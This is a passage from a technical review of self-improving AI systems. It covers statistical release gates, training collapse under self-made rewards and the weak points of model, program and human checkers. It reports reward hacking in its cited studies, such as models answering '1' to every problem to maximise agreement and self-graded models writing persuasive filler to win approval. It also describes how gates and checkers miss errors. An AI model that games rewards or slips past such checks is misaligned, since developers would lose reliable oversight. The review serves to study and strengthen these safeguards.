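| 5% test on each candidate, modelled on PACE | 193 | 4 (2.1%) | 6.5 points |
| 5% divided equally among all 1,600 possible tests | 38 | 0 | 2.4 points |
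| REUSE | 97 | 0 | 7.0 points |

REUSE removed the false promotions without lowering the final accuracy. The greedy gate that edited the incumbent was just as accurate in the end, so its 75 false promotions did no lasting harm. But they would have harmed anyone using the versions in between, the worst of which was 0.9 points less accurate than the version it replaced. A larger test set hardly helped that gate, which still made 71 false promotions with 10,000 examples.

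Development data also helped REUSE, which screened candidates on 20,000 development examples first and used the test set only about four times in 200 rounds. A variant that tested a candidate in every round still made no false promotions, but with 2,000 test examples it averaged only one promotion per run. A developer with little development data should expect results closer to the variant's.

The test does matter when the screening is weak. A further experiment used a smaller development set of 500 examples and looser screening so that more poor candidates reached the test. With 10,000 test examples, the test rejected all nine worthless candidates that reached it. Without the test, the same procedure made six false promotions in ten runs.

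### Fresh tasks for every test

Developers who can test every candidate on new tasks don't need to count histories. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a gate of this kind. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 proposal for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Such proofs are hard to find for a trained model, so Wu and colleagues use a statistical test instead.

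Like REUSE, their gate limits the chance of even one false promotion during the whole run. One version gives the first test half of the permitted error, the second test a sixth and the k-th test 1/(k(k + 1)). The developer freezes the candidate before drawing the test tasks, so the candidate can't depend on them. A failed or interrupted test still uses up its share, and restarting the system must not reset the count. The modifiable part of the system has no access to the evaluator or the error accounts.

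They ran the gate on an image classifier for two rounds, drawing 25,000 test images each time. The first candidate had 3,941 wins and 954 losses and became the incumbent. The second scored 0.43 points higher than its parent on development images, which would have been enough to pass a greedy gate. On the test images it had 401 wins and 405 losses, so the gate rejected it. Two rounds show that the procedure can run from end to end, but they provide little evidence about its error rate.

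In simulations of a small numerical problem, accepting every candidate that passed a quick screen led to at least one false promotion in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. Adding the gate eliminated these false promotions but took about nine times as many evaluations. On a stricter version of the problem, the quick screen alone made no false promotions, so the gate tripled the number of evaluations without filtering out anything harmful.

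The gate also misses many good candidates. Wu and colleagues consider a candidate that wins 55% of its comparisons and loses 45%, with at most 512 comparisons available. At a 5% error level, their test accepts this candidate 29% of the time. At the error level left for the tenth test in a run, their test accepts it only 4.6% of the time, and no test limited to 512 comparisons could accept it more than 14.6% of the time.

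In another set of simulations, the full gate made fewer false promotions than a plain 5% test on each candidate, but its final performance was worse in all four settings. Almost all the false promotions it prevented were of changes that had no effect. A developer who mainly wants to protect users from harmful versions may not find preventing them worth the lost improvements.

### Limiting the share of bad promotions

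A developer might accept an occasional bad promotion in return for more good ones. The TRUST gate in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) therefore limits the expected share of promotions that are bad, rather than the chance that any are.

The gate's error level rises with the number of promotions already made, because one bad promotion among five is a smaller share than one among two. With 30 rounds and a limit of 30% on the bad share, the default level is 1% for the first candidate and 5% once the gate has promoted four. In round 10, after two promotions, it is 3%, while REUSE allows about one in 950,000. A language model reads the run's history and can raise the level for a promising candidate or lower it for a doubtful one, and the guarantee holds even if the model misjudges the candidate.

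Gao and colleagues compared gates on a system that edited its own harness, using two language models and three benchmarks of reading and programming. Each combination had five runs of 30 rounds, with 200 tasks for the gate and 300 others for measuring true performance. The averages over the six combinations are:

| Gate | Accepted changes that brought no improvement | Improving candidates accepted | Final gain |
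|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 45.59% | 51% | 23.6 points |
| PACE | 1.1% | 8% | 22.4 points |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, less strict version | 0% | 0.6% | 2.8 points |
| TRUST | 2.78% | 14% | 24.8 points |

TRUST accepted nearly twice the share of improving candidates that PACE did and finished about 2 points higher. The Statistical Gödel Machine's gate made no errors, but it accepted only three changes across all 30 runs, too few for the system to improve much. The greedy gate accepted half of the improving candidates but finished slightly behind TRUST. Its performance also fell from an earlier peak by an average of up to 5 points, compared with less than 0.1 points for TRUST.

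The proven guarantee is much weaker than these results. In the experiments, a promotion counted as bad for the theorem only if it lost at least 10 points. The theorem guarantees that, on average, no more than 30% of promotions lose that much. It does not limit smaller losses, which could accumulate, as they could with the 10% tolerance of the robot gate that Qin and colleagues tested. The fall from 45.59% to 2.78% was measured, not proven, and those figures include every accepted change that failed to improve performance.

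The theorem also relies on an assumption about reused tasks. TRUST lets the learner see scores, but makes an allowance for the advantage a candidate may gain from tasks that earlier rounds have already used. In the main experiments the allowance was equivalent to 2 points. The learner that combines 25 lucky changes could easily exceed it, since on 200 tasks with a 20% difference rate its lead of 4 standard errors is almost 13 points. An ordinary learner is unlikely to exploit luck so efficiently, but Gao and colleagues have no way to determine the right allowance from data. In one of the six combinations, the share of accepted changes that brought no improvement was 23% with no allowance and zero with three times the usual allowance.

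### Testing a new policy on old records

All these gates require someone to run the candidate. This may be unacceptable when the result depends on how people respond, as with medical advice or recommendations. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh introduced high-confidence policy improvement in 2015, which Wu and colleagues count among the statistical foundations of their own method. It tests the candidate on records of what an earlier version did, before anyone encounters the new one. A policy is a rule that sets the probability of each action in each situation. The earlier version must have chosen its actions partly at random, and the records must include those probabilities.

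Suppose the incumbent in a help service answers a complaint with reply A 90% of the time and reply B 10% of the time. In 1,000 recorded cases, A solved the problem in 80% of its 900 cases and B in 90% of its 100. The candidate would use each reply half the time. To estimate the candidate's success rate, the gate weights each case by the candidate's probability of giving that reply divided by the incumbent's, which is 0.56 for A and 5 for B. The estimate is 85%, compared with 81% for the incumbent.

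The gate calculates a lower bound that the true figure exceeds with, say, 95% confidence, and promotes the candidate only if that bound, rather than the 85% estimate, is above the incumbent's performance. More than half of the estimate comes from only 100 cases, so the bound will be well below 85%. If the candidate would use a reply C that the incumbent never tried, the records contain no evidence about C. The method therefore works best for small departures from what the incumbent already does, and it can't approve a skill that the system has shown only during practice.

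### The score and the sample

Each of these guarantees applies to one score, averaged over one population of tasks. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, the certificate covers the image classifier's accuracy only on a fixed pool of 49,968 images. If users start asking different questions, a gate must test on tasks from the new population before its guarantee covers those questions.

An average can hide serious failures even when the sample is perfect. Suppose a candidate gains 5 points on ordinary questions but fails every question of a type that the incumbent always answered correctly and that makes up one question in 1,000. Its true average gain is still about 4.9 points. Promoting it is not a false promotion under any of the definitions above, and with enough data every gate described here should accept it. A test set of 2,000 questions would contain about two of that type and would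 have a 14% chance of containing none.

The gate also doesn't protect anything the score leaves out. If the score counts only completed tasks, a candidate that deletes a safeguard and completes a few more tasks can pass a significance test without any statistical error. ZayxShawn adds that a gate can't certify improvements that its test set doesn't cover. The calculations also assume the marks are correct, so if the checker misses the same errors as the model, a larger test set only increases statistical confidence in the wrong result.

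## Experiments: models trained on labels they made themselves

In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2020), Arazo, Ortego and colleagues tested self-training on image classifiers. With the plain method, the classifiers fitted their own wrong labels and grew more confident in them, an effect called confirmation bias. Blending pairs of photographs and their labels reduced this effect, as did keeping a minimum number of human-labelled photographs in every training batch.

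*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) had a language model write out its reasoning and trained it on the attempts that reached the correct answer, which was supplied from outside the model. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) did without supplied answers. A model wrote several responses to each request, scored them itself and learned to prefer the ones it had scored highest. It improved over three rounds, though much of the evidence came from another language model's judgement. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, describes later findings of "self-improvement reversal", in which repeated training raises the share of problems a model solves at the first attempt but narrows the range of its answers and makes it worse at unfamiliar tasks.

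More recent experiments have run the loop for hundreds of steps, and many of those runs ended in outright failure.

### Agreement as the reward

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, without giving it any answers. At each step the model attempted each of 16 problems 32 times. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if it gave the majority answer and 0 if it didn't. A parallel run based rewards on the true answers instead. The tests came from three mathematics competitions that were not in the training data.

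For the first few hundred steps, the model improved at about the same rate whether it trained on votes or true answers. On two of three training collections, one of 12,000 problems and one of 919, training on votes matched the best test scores from training on true answers. Wilson and colleagues estimate from the published charts that training on the 12,000 problems raised the model's score on a different set of 500 problems from 43% to 78.5% when it used votes, and to 78% when it used true answers.

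The third collection, DAPO, contains 17,398 harder problems. Here accuracy rose to roughly twice its starting level after 400 to 600 steps and then fell, while the run with true answers kept improving. By step 1,200 the model was answering "1" to every problem, along with incoherent text.

That behaviour receives the maximum reward, because all 32 attempts agree. Shafayat and colleagues note that the reward encourages consistency whether or not the answers are correct. Early in training this also favours correct answers, because the answers a model gives most often tend to be its better ones. Later, the model can raise agreement more easily by ignoring the problem than by solving it. The researchers suspect that this happens sooner on hard problems. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO but stayed stable on the 12,000 easier problems. The 7B model did collapse on the easier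 set, but only after more than two passes through it.

More of the same training can't reverse a complete collapse. The training compares each attempt's reward with those of the other attempts at the same problem, so when all 32 give the same answer, their rewards are identical and the model has nothing to learn from.

### Which models hold up

Most other models do worse with votes. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models on 1,024 problems in mathematics or science, using the most common of a model's 16 answers as the label. Only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had already been trained on an extra trillion tokens (word fragments) of mathematical text, stayed stable, and only on mathematics, though it also improved on science. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at mathematics while its reward went up.

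The general-purpose Qwen2.5-3B improved at science for a while, then collapsed after about 500 steps. At step 846, when asked how much sucrose a solution needs, it correctly worked out 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer. On a question about a spinning wheel, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. Both attempts earned the full reward, which was based on a vote that counts only final answers. A person reading the working might notice the contradiction, but software that extracts the final answer would pass on the zero.

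Rahman and colleagues also rewarded models for being confident in their own text instead of for agreeing with a vote. Performance collapsed in every setting, after about 200 steps even for the specialised model on mathematics. None of these runs was entirely free of outside labels, because the researchers had selected problems that each model solved at least once and at most 15 times in 16 tries, which requires knowing the true answers.

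Models with stronger prior training in the subject generally last longer before collapsing. These experiments don't show that frontier models would be safe, because the models trained had only 1.5 to 14 billion weights, and the 14-billion model collapsed on DAPO just as the 7-billion one did.

### Asking the model whether it is right

Voting needs final answers that can be matched exactly. When a task has no such answers, a model can grade its own work. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, had Qwen3-4B-Base solve school mathematics problems and then asked the same model, "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to "Yes". Averaged over six trials, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90% and stayed close throughout to the accuracy achieved by training on true answers.

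Training then continued far past the point where accuracy levelled off. Accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled up with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", or repeated the final answer over and over. The model had learned to write text that makes a "Yes" more likely whether or not the answer is right.

Rentschler and Roberts used a panel of judges, averaging the verdicts of the model itself and frozen models from three other developers. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the model found templates that most of the judges accepted.

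### A collapse with an outside grader

Such failures can also occur without wrong labels. Lin trained Qwen2.5-7B on competitive programming, using rewards from a program that graded its code. In one run, the share of problems solved at the first attempt rose from 25% to 81% within 50 steps, then fell to near zero by step 200, though neither the task nor the grader had changed. Lin suggests that continued training narrowed the model to a few patterns that had earned rewards and overwrote its broader programming skill.

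The same rise and fall appeared, across several random seeds, in chains of ten short runs with models of 3 and 7 billion weights. Penalising the model for drifting from its earlier state didn't prevent it. (A single trial with another developer's model, Gemma-3-4B, peaked at 32.8% and ended at zero.)

So an external check doesn't guarantee stable training. But when Lin's models failed, their reward fell too, so anyone monitoring the training could see the failure.

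### A failure that looks like success

When a model is trained on rewards it makes itself, a drop in accuracy may not show up as a drop in reward. In the DAPO run, the vote reward jumped at about the time accuracy fell, and the reward of the model that graded itself kept rising as the model got worse. Even in a short run without a collapse, Wilson and colleagues found that the gap between agreement with the vote and actual accuracy, which can be measured only with true answers, widened from 9 to 15 points. The gap stayed at 9 or 10 points in a parallel run trained on true answers.

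A release gate that compared the candidate and the incumbent by how consistently each answers would promote the model that outputs "1" for every question. A gate that checked both models against independent answers would reject it, and the collapse would waste only the practice.

Some signs of failure can be detected without labels. Shafayat and colleagues also tracked how far the model's output probabilities had moved from those of the original model, and this distance rose sharply exactly when performance began to fall. Counting how many different problems receive the same final answer would also have exposed the runs that ended in "1" and "0". These checks can catch crude failures, but both might miss a model that becomes confidently wrong about one topic. Useful training also moves a model away from its starting point, so a growing distance does not always indicate failure.

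### Why wrong votes can still help

Wilson and colleagues report results that seem to contradict all this. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice from the same starting point on the same mathematics problems, once with votes as the labels and once with true answers. At step 20, the model sometimes solved and sometimes failed 165 of the 256 problems in a batch, and the vote was wrong on 81 of those 165. Yet the update from the votes contained 98% of the update from the true answers, plus a component at right angles to it about a quarter as large.

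This fits their argument that scattered errors largely cancel within a batch. An experiment by Rahman and colleagues also fits it. They replaced some of the true answers to 2,048 problems with the model's most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved at mathematics and science when 70% of the labels were wrong, but Llama models got worse at 50%, as did Qwen models on graph puzzles.

The model also improved on problems outside the practice set. Before training, its majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest test problems. After 20 steps of training on votes, the majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would flip. It became wrong on only 3 of the 68 problems it had originally got right. So the training did more than reinforce the answer the model already favoured for each practice question.

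Training on votes was still less effective than training on true answers. On all 500 test problems, the accuracy of a single answer rose almost as much with votes (23.7 points) as with true answers (26.2 points). But the accuracy of a majority vote over 64 answers rose from 74.7% to only 77.2% after training on votes, compared with 84.5% after training on true answers. The model trained on votes mostly learned to give in one attempt the answer it would previously have reached by voting. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen models also improve under some rewards unrelated to correctness, so the votes may not account for the whole gain.

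Do these results conflict with the collapses? The length of the runs suggests not.

| Run trained on votes | Questions per step | Questions processed | Passes through the data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues, whole run | 256 | 6,656 | 0.2 | Steady gains |
| Shafayat and colleagues, 7B model on DAPO, up to the peak | 16 | 6,400 to 9,600 | 0.4 to 0.6 | Collapse after the peak |
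| Shafayat and colleagues, 7B model on 919 problems, whole run | 16 | about 9,200 | 10 | No collapse |
| Rahman and colleagues, 3B model on science, up to the collapse | 64 | about 32,000 | 31 | Collapse |

The run by Wilson and colleagues stops after about as many questions as the DAPO run needed to reach its peak, so it doesn't show what happens after that point. It also used much larger batches. On the three models they measured, the shared direction of the correct labels outweighs the noise from individual questions only when batches exceed 37 to 66 questions, depending on the model. The DAPO run used batches of 16.

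Wilson and colleagues' warning about repeated questions fits the science run, which made 31 passes. It doesn't fit the DAPO run, which began to fail during its first pass, or the run on 919 problems, which completed ten without failing. Difficulty probably matters too, but none of the experiments cleanly separates its effect from those of batch size and repetition.

The collapsed models fit the theory in one respect, because their errors are no longer scattered when the vote on every question is "0". The theory explains why training on votes works at first, but not how the errors become aligned. Wilson and colleagues found a hint of this over nine consecutive steps, when the errors from one step to the next were slightly aligned and accumulated a little faster than independent errors would. The model's outputs also became much more random after step 15, which they don't analyse. The collapsed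 DAPO model produced near-random text too, but nobody has tested whether the two have the same cause.

### Fixing the labels in advance

The wrong labels in the 70% experiment did not change during training, whereas a live vote changes along with the model. This suggests taking the vote only once, before training. Shafayat and colleagues had the original model vote on every problem, stored the results and trained on them. Training stayed stable, and the model performed about as well as it had with live votes. With stored labels, a model that answers "1" to every problem is rewarded only when the stored label is 1.

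Stored labels become less useful as training proceeds. At step 20, Wilson and colleagues compared live votes with votes from the starting model. The live votes were right on 35% of problems and the old votes on 33%, but the old votes delivered only 63% of the true-answer update, compared with 98% for the live ones. Over a long run, a sensible compromise might be to store labels from the incumbent and refresh them only when a candidate passes an external release gate, though none of these studies tested this.

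Freezing a judge offers less protection than freezing the labels. Rentschler and Roberts used frozen judges from several model families, and with two of them accuracy peaked and then declined. A frozen label stays the same whatever the model writes, but a frozen judge has to evaluate new text, and training keeps pushing the model toward text that the judge wrongly approves.

Developers can also restrict practice to easier problems. Shafayat and colleagues trained on only the third of DAPO where the original model's votes agreed most, which they could select without true answers. Training ran for three passes without collapsing, and the model became about as accurate as one trained on the full set with true answers. When they instead used true answers to choose the easiest third, agreement quickly settled around 90%, so the model had little left to gain by agreeing more. They think training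 could still collapse later.

### Stopping at the peak

The simplest use of true answers is to decide when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, and stopped where accuracy on them peaked. Performance on the other test sets was close to its best at the same step. With 174 problems, the standard error is up to about 4 points, which is small enough to detect a collapse but too large to rank neighbouring versions. The developer also can't reuse these problems as the release gate's held-out set, having already used them to choose the version.

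Stopping in time also depends on saving versions of the model often enough. In Lin's chains of 20-step runs, success typically began to fall around step 17, so testing only at the end of each run would have measured only the damaged model. Lin's rule was to carry the best version into the next run and give that run three more steps than the version had needed. With the 7B model, this raised average success at the end of the chain from 11.8% to 22.2%.

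GRPO, a training method that scores each attempt relative to others at the same problem, reached 20.7% on its own but still lost about 17 points between the peak and the end of each short run. Adding the stopping rule to GRPO helped in two of three chains. The third collapsed in its last run, which lowered the average to 17.0%. The rule sets each run's length from the previous run's peak, so it can miss a collapse that comes early.

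### A few true answers during training

Training can also use correct answers in the reward. Rentschler and Roberts repeated their long self-grading run but gave the judge the correct answer to some of the problems. Accuracy stayed stable when they did this for 10% of problems and slipped only slightly when they did it for 1%.

The logarithm in the reward may partly explain why one problem in a hundred is enough, even though persuasive nonsense still raises the model's reward on the other 99. Suppose, with invented figures, that the judge gives a sound solution a 95% chance of "Yes" and a persuasive wrong one 99%. The wrong one gains 0.04 in reward. If the judge can see the true answer and its "Yes" drops to 0.1%, the wrong one loses about 6.9. At one problem in a hundred, that is an average loss of 0.07, which outweighs the 0.04 gain. The model attempts each problem without knowing whether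 the judge has the answer, so it can't limit its persuasive wrong solutions to problems where the judge doesn't.

This is a new form of the remedy that Arazo and colleagues found for image classifiers. The evidence for language models is still thin because it comes from one model on school problems with whole-number answers. A reward on a different scale might need a larger share of true answers, and true answers in arithmetic may not reduce errors in another subject.

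Outside labels can also help before practice begins. Rahman and colleagues first trained the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on 43,500 mathematics problems with full worked reasoning and verified answers. Training on votes then produced modest gains, which were larger when the model had first been trained on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. When the same problems came with only their final solutions and no reasoning, training on votes failed with or without the extra text.

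## Experiments: how well models, programs and people catch the errors

Data filters and release gates need a checker. How many errors it catches depends largely on what it has in common with the system it checks. A model reviewing its own work has the same weights and gaps in knowledge. A second model may have learned from much of the same text. A compiler has nothing in common with the model, but it checks very little. People have knowledge that models and compilers lack, but they get tired and tend to trust the machine.

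### A model reviewing its own code

Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, trained four open code models on programs that the models had written themselves. In each of five rounds, the current model wrote programs from a fixed set of prompts, a review rule selected 5,000 of them, and the model trained on the selection. The experiment compared five rules:

- No review, which accepts every program.
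- Compilation, which accepts a program if Python can compile it.
- Quality, which requires at least 50 tokens and not too much repetition.
- Perplexity, a self-check that prefers programs to which the model itself gives a high probability.
- Good or bad, a self-check that compares the probabilities the model gives to the words "good" and "bad" as a verdict on each program. It keeps the top quarter of 20,000 programs.

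The table gives the percentage of problems solved on two sets of short Python exercises, HumanEval+ and then MBPP+. For each model, it shows the best outside check and the best self-check, judged by HumanEval+ results after five rounds.

| Model | Before training | No review | Best outside check | Best self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder, 1.1 billion weights | 17.1 / 29.4 | 7.3 / 1.9 | 7.9 / 3.4 | 10.4 / 5.8 |
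| Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5 billion | 37.2 / 58.2 | 4.3 / 8.2 | 9.8 / 12.7 | 12.2 / 7.1 |
| StarCoder2, 3 billion | 27.4 / 49.2 | 10.4 / 17.2 | 9.2 / 9.8 | 12.2 / 6.6 |
| Code Llama, 7 billion | 28.7 / 38.8 | 13.4 / 21.4 | 17.1 / 9.0 | 13.4 / 17.5 |

Every model lost more than a third of its starting score under every rule. The table doesn't show outside checks doing better, although Song and colleagues conclude that stable training needs outside verification. A self-check came first on HumanEval+ for three of the four models. On MBPP+, two models did better with no review than with either kind of check.

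Most of these differences are too small to rank the rules. HumanEval+ has 164 problems, so SantaCoder's scores of 10.4% and 7.3% equal 17 and 12 problems. The published procedure specifies 200 attempts per problem, but every score corresponds to a whole number of problems, which is what one attempt per problem would produce. Another test also suggests a lot of random variation. The model kept 23% of its starting HumanEval score with an outside check's verdicts unchanged, 4% when the researchers reversed 5% of them at random, and 26% when they reversed 20%. More noise is very unlikely to have helped, so luck probably explains much of the difference.

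Song and colleagues' main warning is that the good-or-bad check became a rubber stamp, with its scores rising while correctness fell. Their table shows a similar pattern for the perplexity check on SantaCoder, where the pass rate rose from 16.7% to 23.5% over the five rounds while the MBPP+ score fell from 14.3% to 3.2%. (The written procedure would fix the pass rate at 25%, so the published rate must measure something slightly different.) On StarCoder2, the pass rate hardly changed while the score halved.

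The paper calls its outside checks "human-style" because the model doesn't set the standard, just as it wouldn't with a human reviewer. No person reviewed any code, and the two rules automate only a small part of a reviewer's work. For example, a program that subtracts where it should add will still compile.

Compilation is a weak check on whether a program works, as a breakdown of 500 programs shows. With the compilation check, 89.4% passed an execution test in the tenth round of a longer run, compared with 34.6% in the fifth round without review. However, this test also passed programs that stopped because a software library was missing. Only 11.4% ran without any error, compared with 4.0% without review. The experiment is therefore evidence about weak outside checks, and doesn't show what would happen if programs had to pass tests of their answers before the model trained on them.

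Song and colleagues also tried replacing 5% of the training set with fresh, verified code. The model kept 18% of its starting score, compared with 25% when it trained only on its own code. By contrast, true answers to 10% of problems kept training stable in Rentschler and Roberts's self-grading experiment. This may be because their model learned from rewards, so rewards based on true answers could penalise a bad habit wherever the model showed it. A model that learns by imitation keeps copying the mistakes in the other 95% of its data.

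### When approval carries no information

Song and colleagues also prove a theorem about self-checks. Suppose a model answers a programming task with program A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. A filter that accepts A four times in five and the others one time in five changes the mix to 80% A, 12% B and 8% C, so the next model will write A more often. If the filter accepts all three equally often, the mix doesn't change.

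More generally, the theorem states that if a self-check comes to have the same chance of accepting any program the model is likely to write, training on the accepted programs is the same as training on all of them. The acceptance rate doesn't matter, so a check can reject most programs without changing the mix.

The proof doesn't show that a self-check will ever reach this state. Song and colleagues think it does so gradually, because as the model's output narrows to a few patterns, what it rates as good code narrows in the same way. The experiment is too noisy to show whether this happened.

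A companion result covers self-checks that still work to some degree. Let ε be the largest difference, over all possible programs, between the self-check's chance of accepting a program and a sound outside reviewer's chance. Let z be the share of the model's output that the outside reviewer would accept. On a scale from 0 for identical to 2 for no overlap, the training data that the two would select differ by at most

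2ε / (z − ε).

If ε is 5% and the outside reviewer would accept half the output, the limit is 0.22, so at most about 11% of the training data would differ. If the reviewer would accept only 10%, the limit is 2, which is no guarantee. So a self-check can become useless as the model gets worse or the tasks get harder, even if its accuracy stays the same, because good programs become rare and the check's mistakes make up more of what it accepts.

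### Training a model to check

The best-known negative result on self-checking comes from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked models to review and revise their answers to reasoning problems without outside feedback, and accuracy usually fell. They also pointed out that some earlier successes had used the true answers to decide when a model should stop revising, but a user with a new question doesn't have the true answer.

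Those models had no special training in checking, but *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model that did. DeepSeek used proofs that mathematicians had marked to train a verifier to find faults and give a score. The verifier could give a proof the right score while inventing faults in it, so DeepSeek trained another model to check whether the reported faults were real. DeepSeek then used the verifier's scores as rewards for a model that writes proofs, which it also rewarded for assessing its own proofs honestly.

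Using a lot of computation on each problem, the system reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. The 2023 result therefore no longer describes a general limit on what models can check.

The verifier still needed the human marks as its initial standard. DeepSeek also had to keep improving it, because the generation-verification gap (the advantage of judging proofs over producing them) shrinks as the proof writer gets better. To label later training data, DeepSeek ran the verifier many times on each difficult proof and combined the verdicts. This reduces random mistakes but doesn't reveal a fault that the verifier misses every time. Mathematical proof also suits this method because experts usually agree on whether a proof is complete. A verifier for legal or medical advice would have to learn from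 marks that experts dispute.

### Borrowing another model

Using a different model as the reviewer avoids one known bias, models' preference for their own writing. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that language models scored their own summaries higher than summaries by other models or by people, even where human judges saw no difference in quality. The models could often recognize their own text, and further training that improved this ability also strengthened the preference. Song and colleagues cite this bias to explain why a self-check might drift, but they didn't measure it in their experiment.

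Self-preference is more dangerous in a data filter than in a comparison between two versions. A filter judges examples one at a time, so it can favour everything written in the model's own style, including the mistakes. In a comparison, if both versions were trained from the same base model, the judge may favour them about equally, which cancels some of the bias.

Different models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that on one dataset, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would match only a third of the time. The paper also found more overlap between models from the same developer.

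This matters most when the checker answers the question itself and approves answers that match its own. Suppose both models are wrong on 10% of questions. If their errors were unrelated and spread evenly over three wrong options, the checker would approve a wrong answer on about one question in 300. Now suppose the checker is also wrong on half of the questions the first model gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer on 60% of those. It then approves a wrong answer on 3% of questions, nine times as many, although neither model has become less accurate. A developer therefore needs to measure how often the checker approves the first model's actual mistakes, because the accuracy of each model alone doesn't show this.

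### What running the program adds

A reviewer that only reads a record of an agent's work can miss failures that are obvious when the work is run. *GUARD* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a system that edits an agent's harness without access to correct answers. In the main tests, one model, Gemini 4, did the tasks, reviewed the results and wrote the edits.

Before the agent starts a task, the reviewer turns the instructions into a fixed list of yes-or-no requirements, such as whether a message was sent to the right person. Once the agent has finished, the full system checks what requirements it can in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the working environment. The model judges the rest by reading the record of the attempt.

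In tests on calendar tasks, Zhang and colleagues looked at attempts whose execution had failed. Without the sandbox, the reviewer gave a passing score to 12 of 54 such attempts (22.2%), though with so few attempts the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 35%. With the sandbox, the reviewer passed none of 23. The scoring rule guarantees this result, because it gives a zero to any attempt with a serious sandbox error, regardless of the model's assessment. The improvement therefore came from the rule, not from better judgment by the model.

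An attempt can run without error and still fall well short of what the user asked for. Across 4,059 attempts, those that passed the sandbox checks averaged 73.9% under the benchmark's official marking, and those that failed averaged 46.0%.

The part of the review that depends on reading was better at comparing versions of the harness than at scoring single attempts. On a test of memory across sessions, the reviewer's scores for 114 attempts were about right on average but correlated only weakly (0.37) with the official scores. When asked which of two versions of the harness was better, the reviewer agreed with the official results on 82% of 169 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. This suggests that such a reviewer is more useful for comparing a new version with the current one than for approving single answers.

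Because the reviewer writes a fixed list before the attempt, the agent can't persuade the reviewer to relax the requirements afterwards. But if the model misreads the instructions the same way when it writes the list and when it does the task, the work will meet the list's requirements despite the error.

### What tests and proofs leave out

Testing a program's answers is a stronger check than compiling it, but tests cover only the cases someone thought to include. The scores in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* give a rough estimate of how many errors tests miss. HumanEval has seven to nine tests per problem, and HumanEval+ has the same problems with many more tests. Before self-training, Qwen2.5-Coder solved 45.1% of the problems by the original tests and 37.2% by the fuller ones, so about 18% of the programs that passed the original tests were wrong. Across all four models, on HumanEval and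 a similar pair of test sets for MBPP, the share ranged from about 10% to 18%.

If a data filter and a release gate both relied on the original tests, they would miss the same wrong programs. Those programs would fail mostly on unusual inputs that the test writers forgot.

A test can also check for the wrong thing. Suppose a shop wants to give a discount on orders of £100 or more, but the written instruction reads "over £100". The model writes a program that refuses the discount at exactly £100, and a developer working from the same instruction writes tests that require this. The program passes every test, and more tests based on that instruction would not find the mistake.

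The same limit applies to proof checkers such as Lean, which accept a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. Persuasive writing has no effect on them, so a model can't learn to pass them with convincing nonsense, as self-graded models did. But a proof checker only confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement it was given, and someone still has to translate the original problem into that statement. If the translation contains contradictory assumptions, such as a number that is both even and odd, any statement can be proved from them, and the checker will correctly accept a proof of a worthless result.

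This is a particular risk when the practising model writes both the statement and the proof. Rewarding accepted proofs then also rewards statements that are easy to prove, including mistaken ones. A developer can keep the check outside the model's control by fixing the statements in advance or by having an independent person compare them with the original problems. Comparing the statements takes less reading than checking the whole proof, but the program can't do it.

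### People given wrong advice

A human reviewer can notice that a specification makes no sense, but only if the reviewer judges it independently. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested whether radiologists do this when they see suggestions they believe come from an AI system. Twenty-seven radiologists assigned breast X-rays to standard risk categories with the help of these suggestions, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong.

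The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group fell from 82% to 46%.

Adding a human reviewer to a release gate may therefore provide less independent evidence than it seems to. If reviewers first see that an automatic check has passed, their verdict partly repeats the automatic one. Having them decide before they see the automatic verdict would avoid this, though it takes more time than confirming a result.

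People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for target objects in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. Searching a picture differs from reading code or checking facts, so these figures won't apply directly to human review. But if the same tendency holds, human review will become less reliable as a practising system improves, because reviewers who have approved hundreds of good answers in a row expect the next one to be good.

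### Reviewing at twice the pace

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what happened to human review at a software company when AI tools greatly increased the amount of code. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, and merging it adds the change to the product. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

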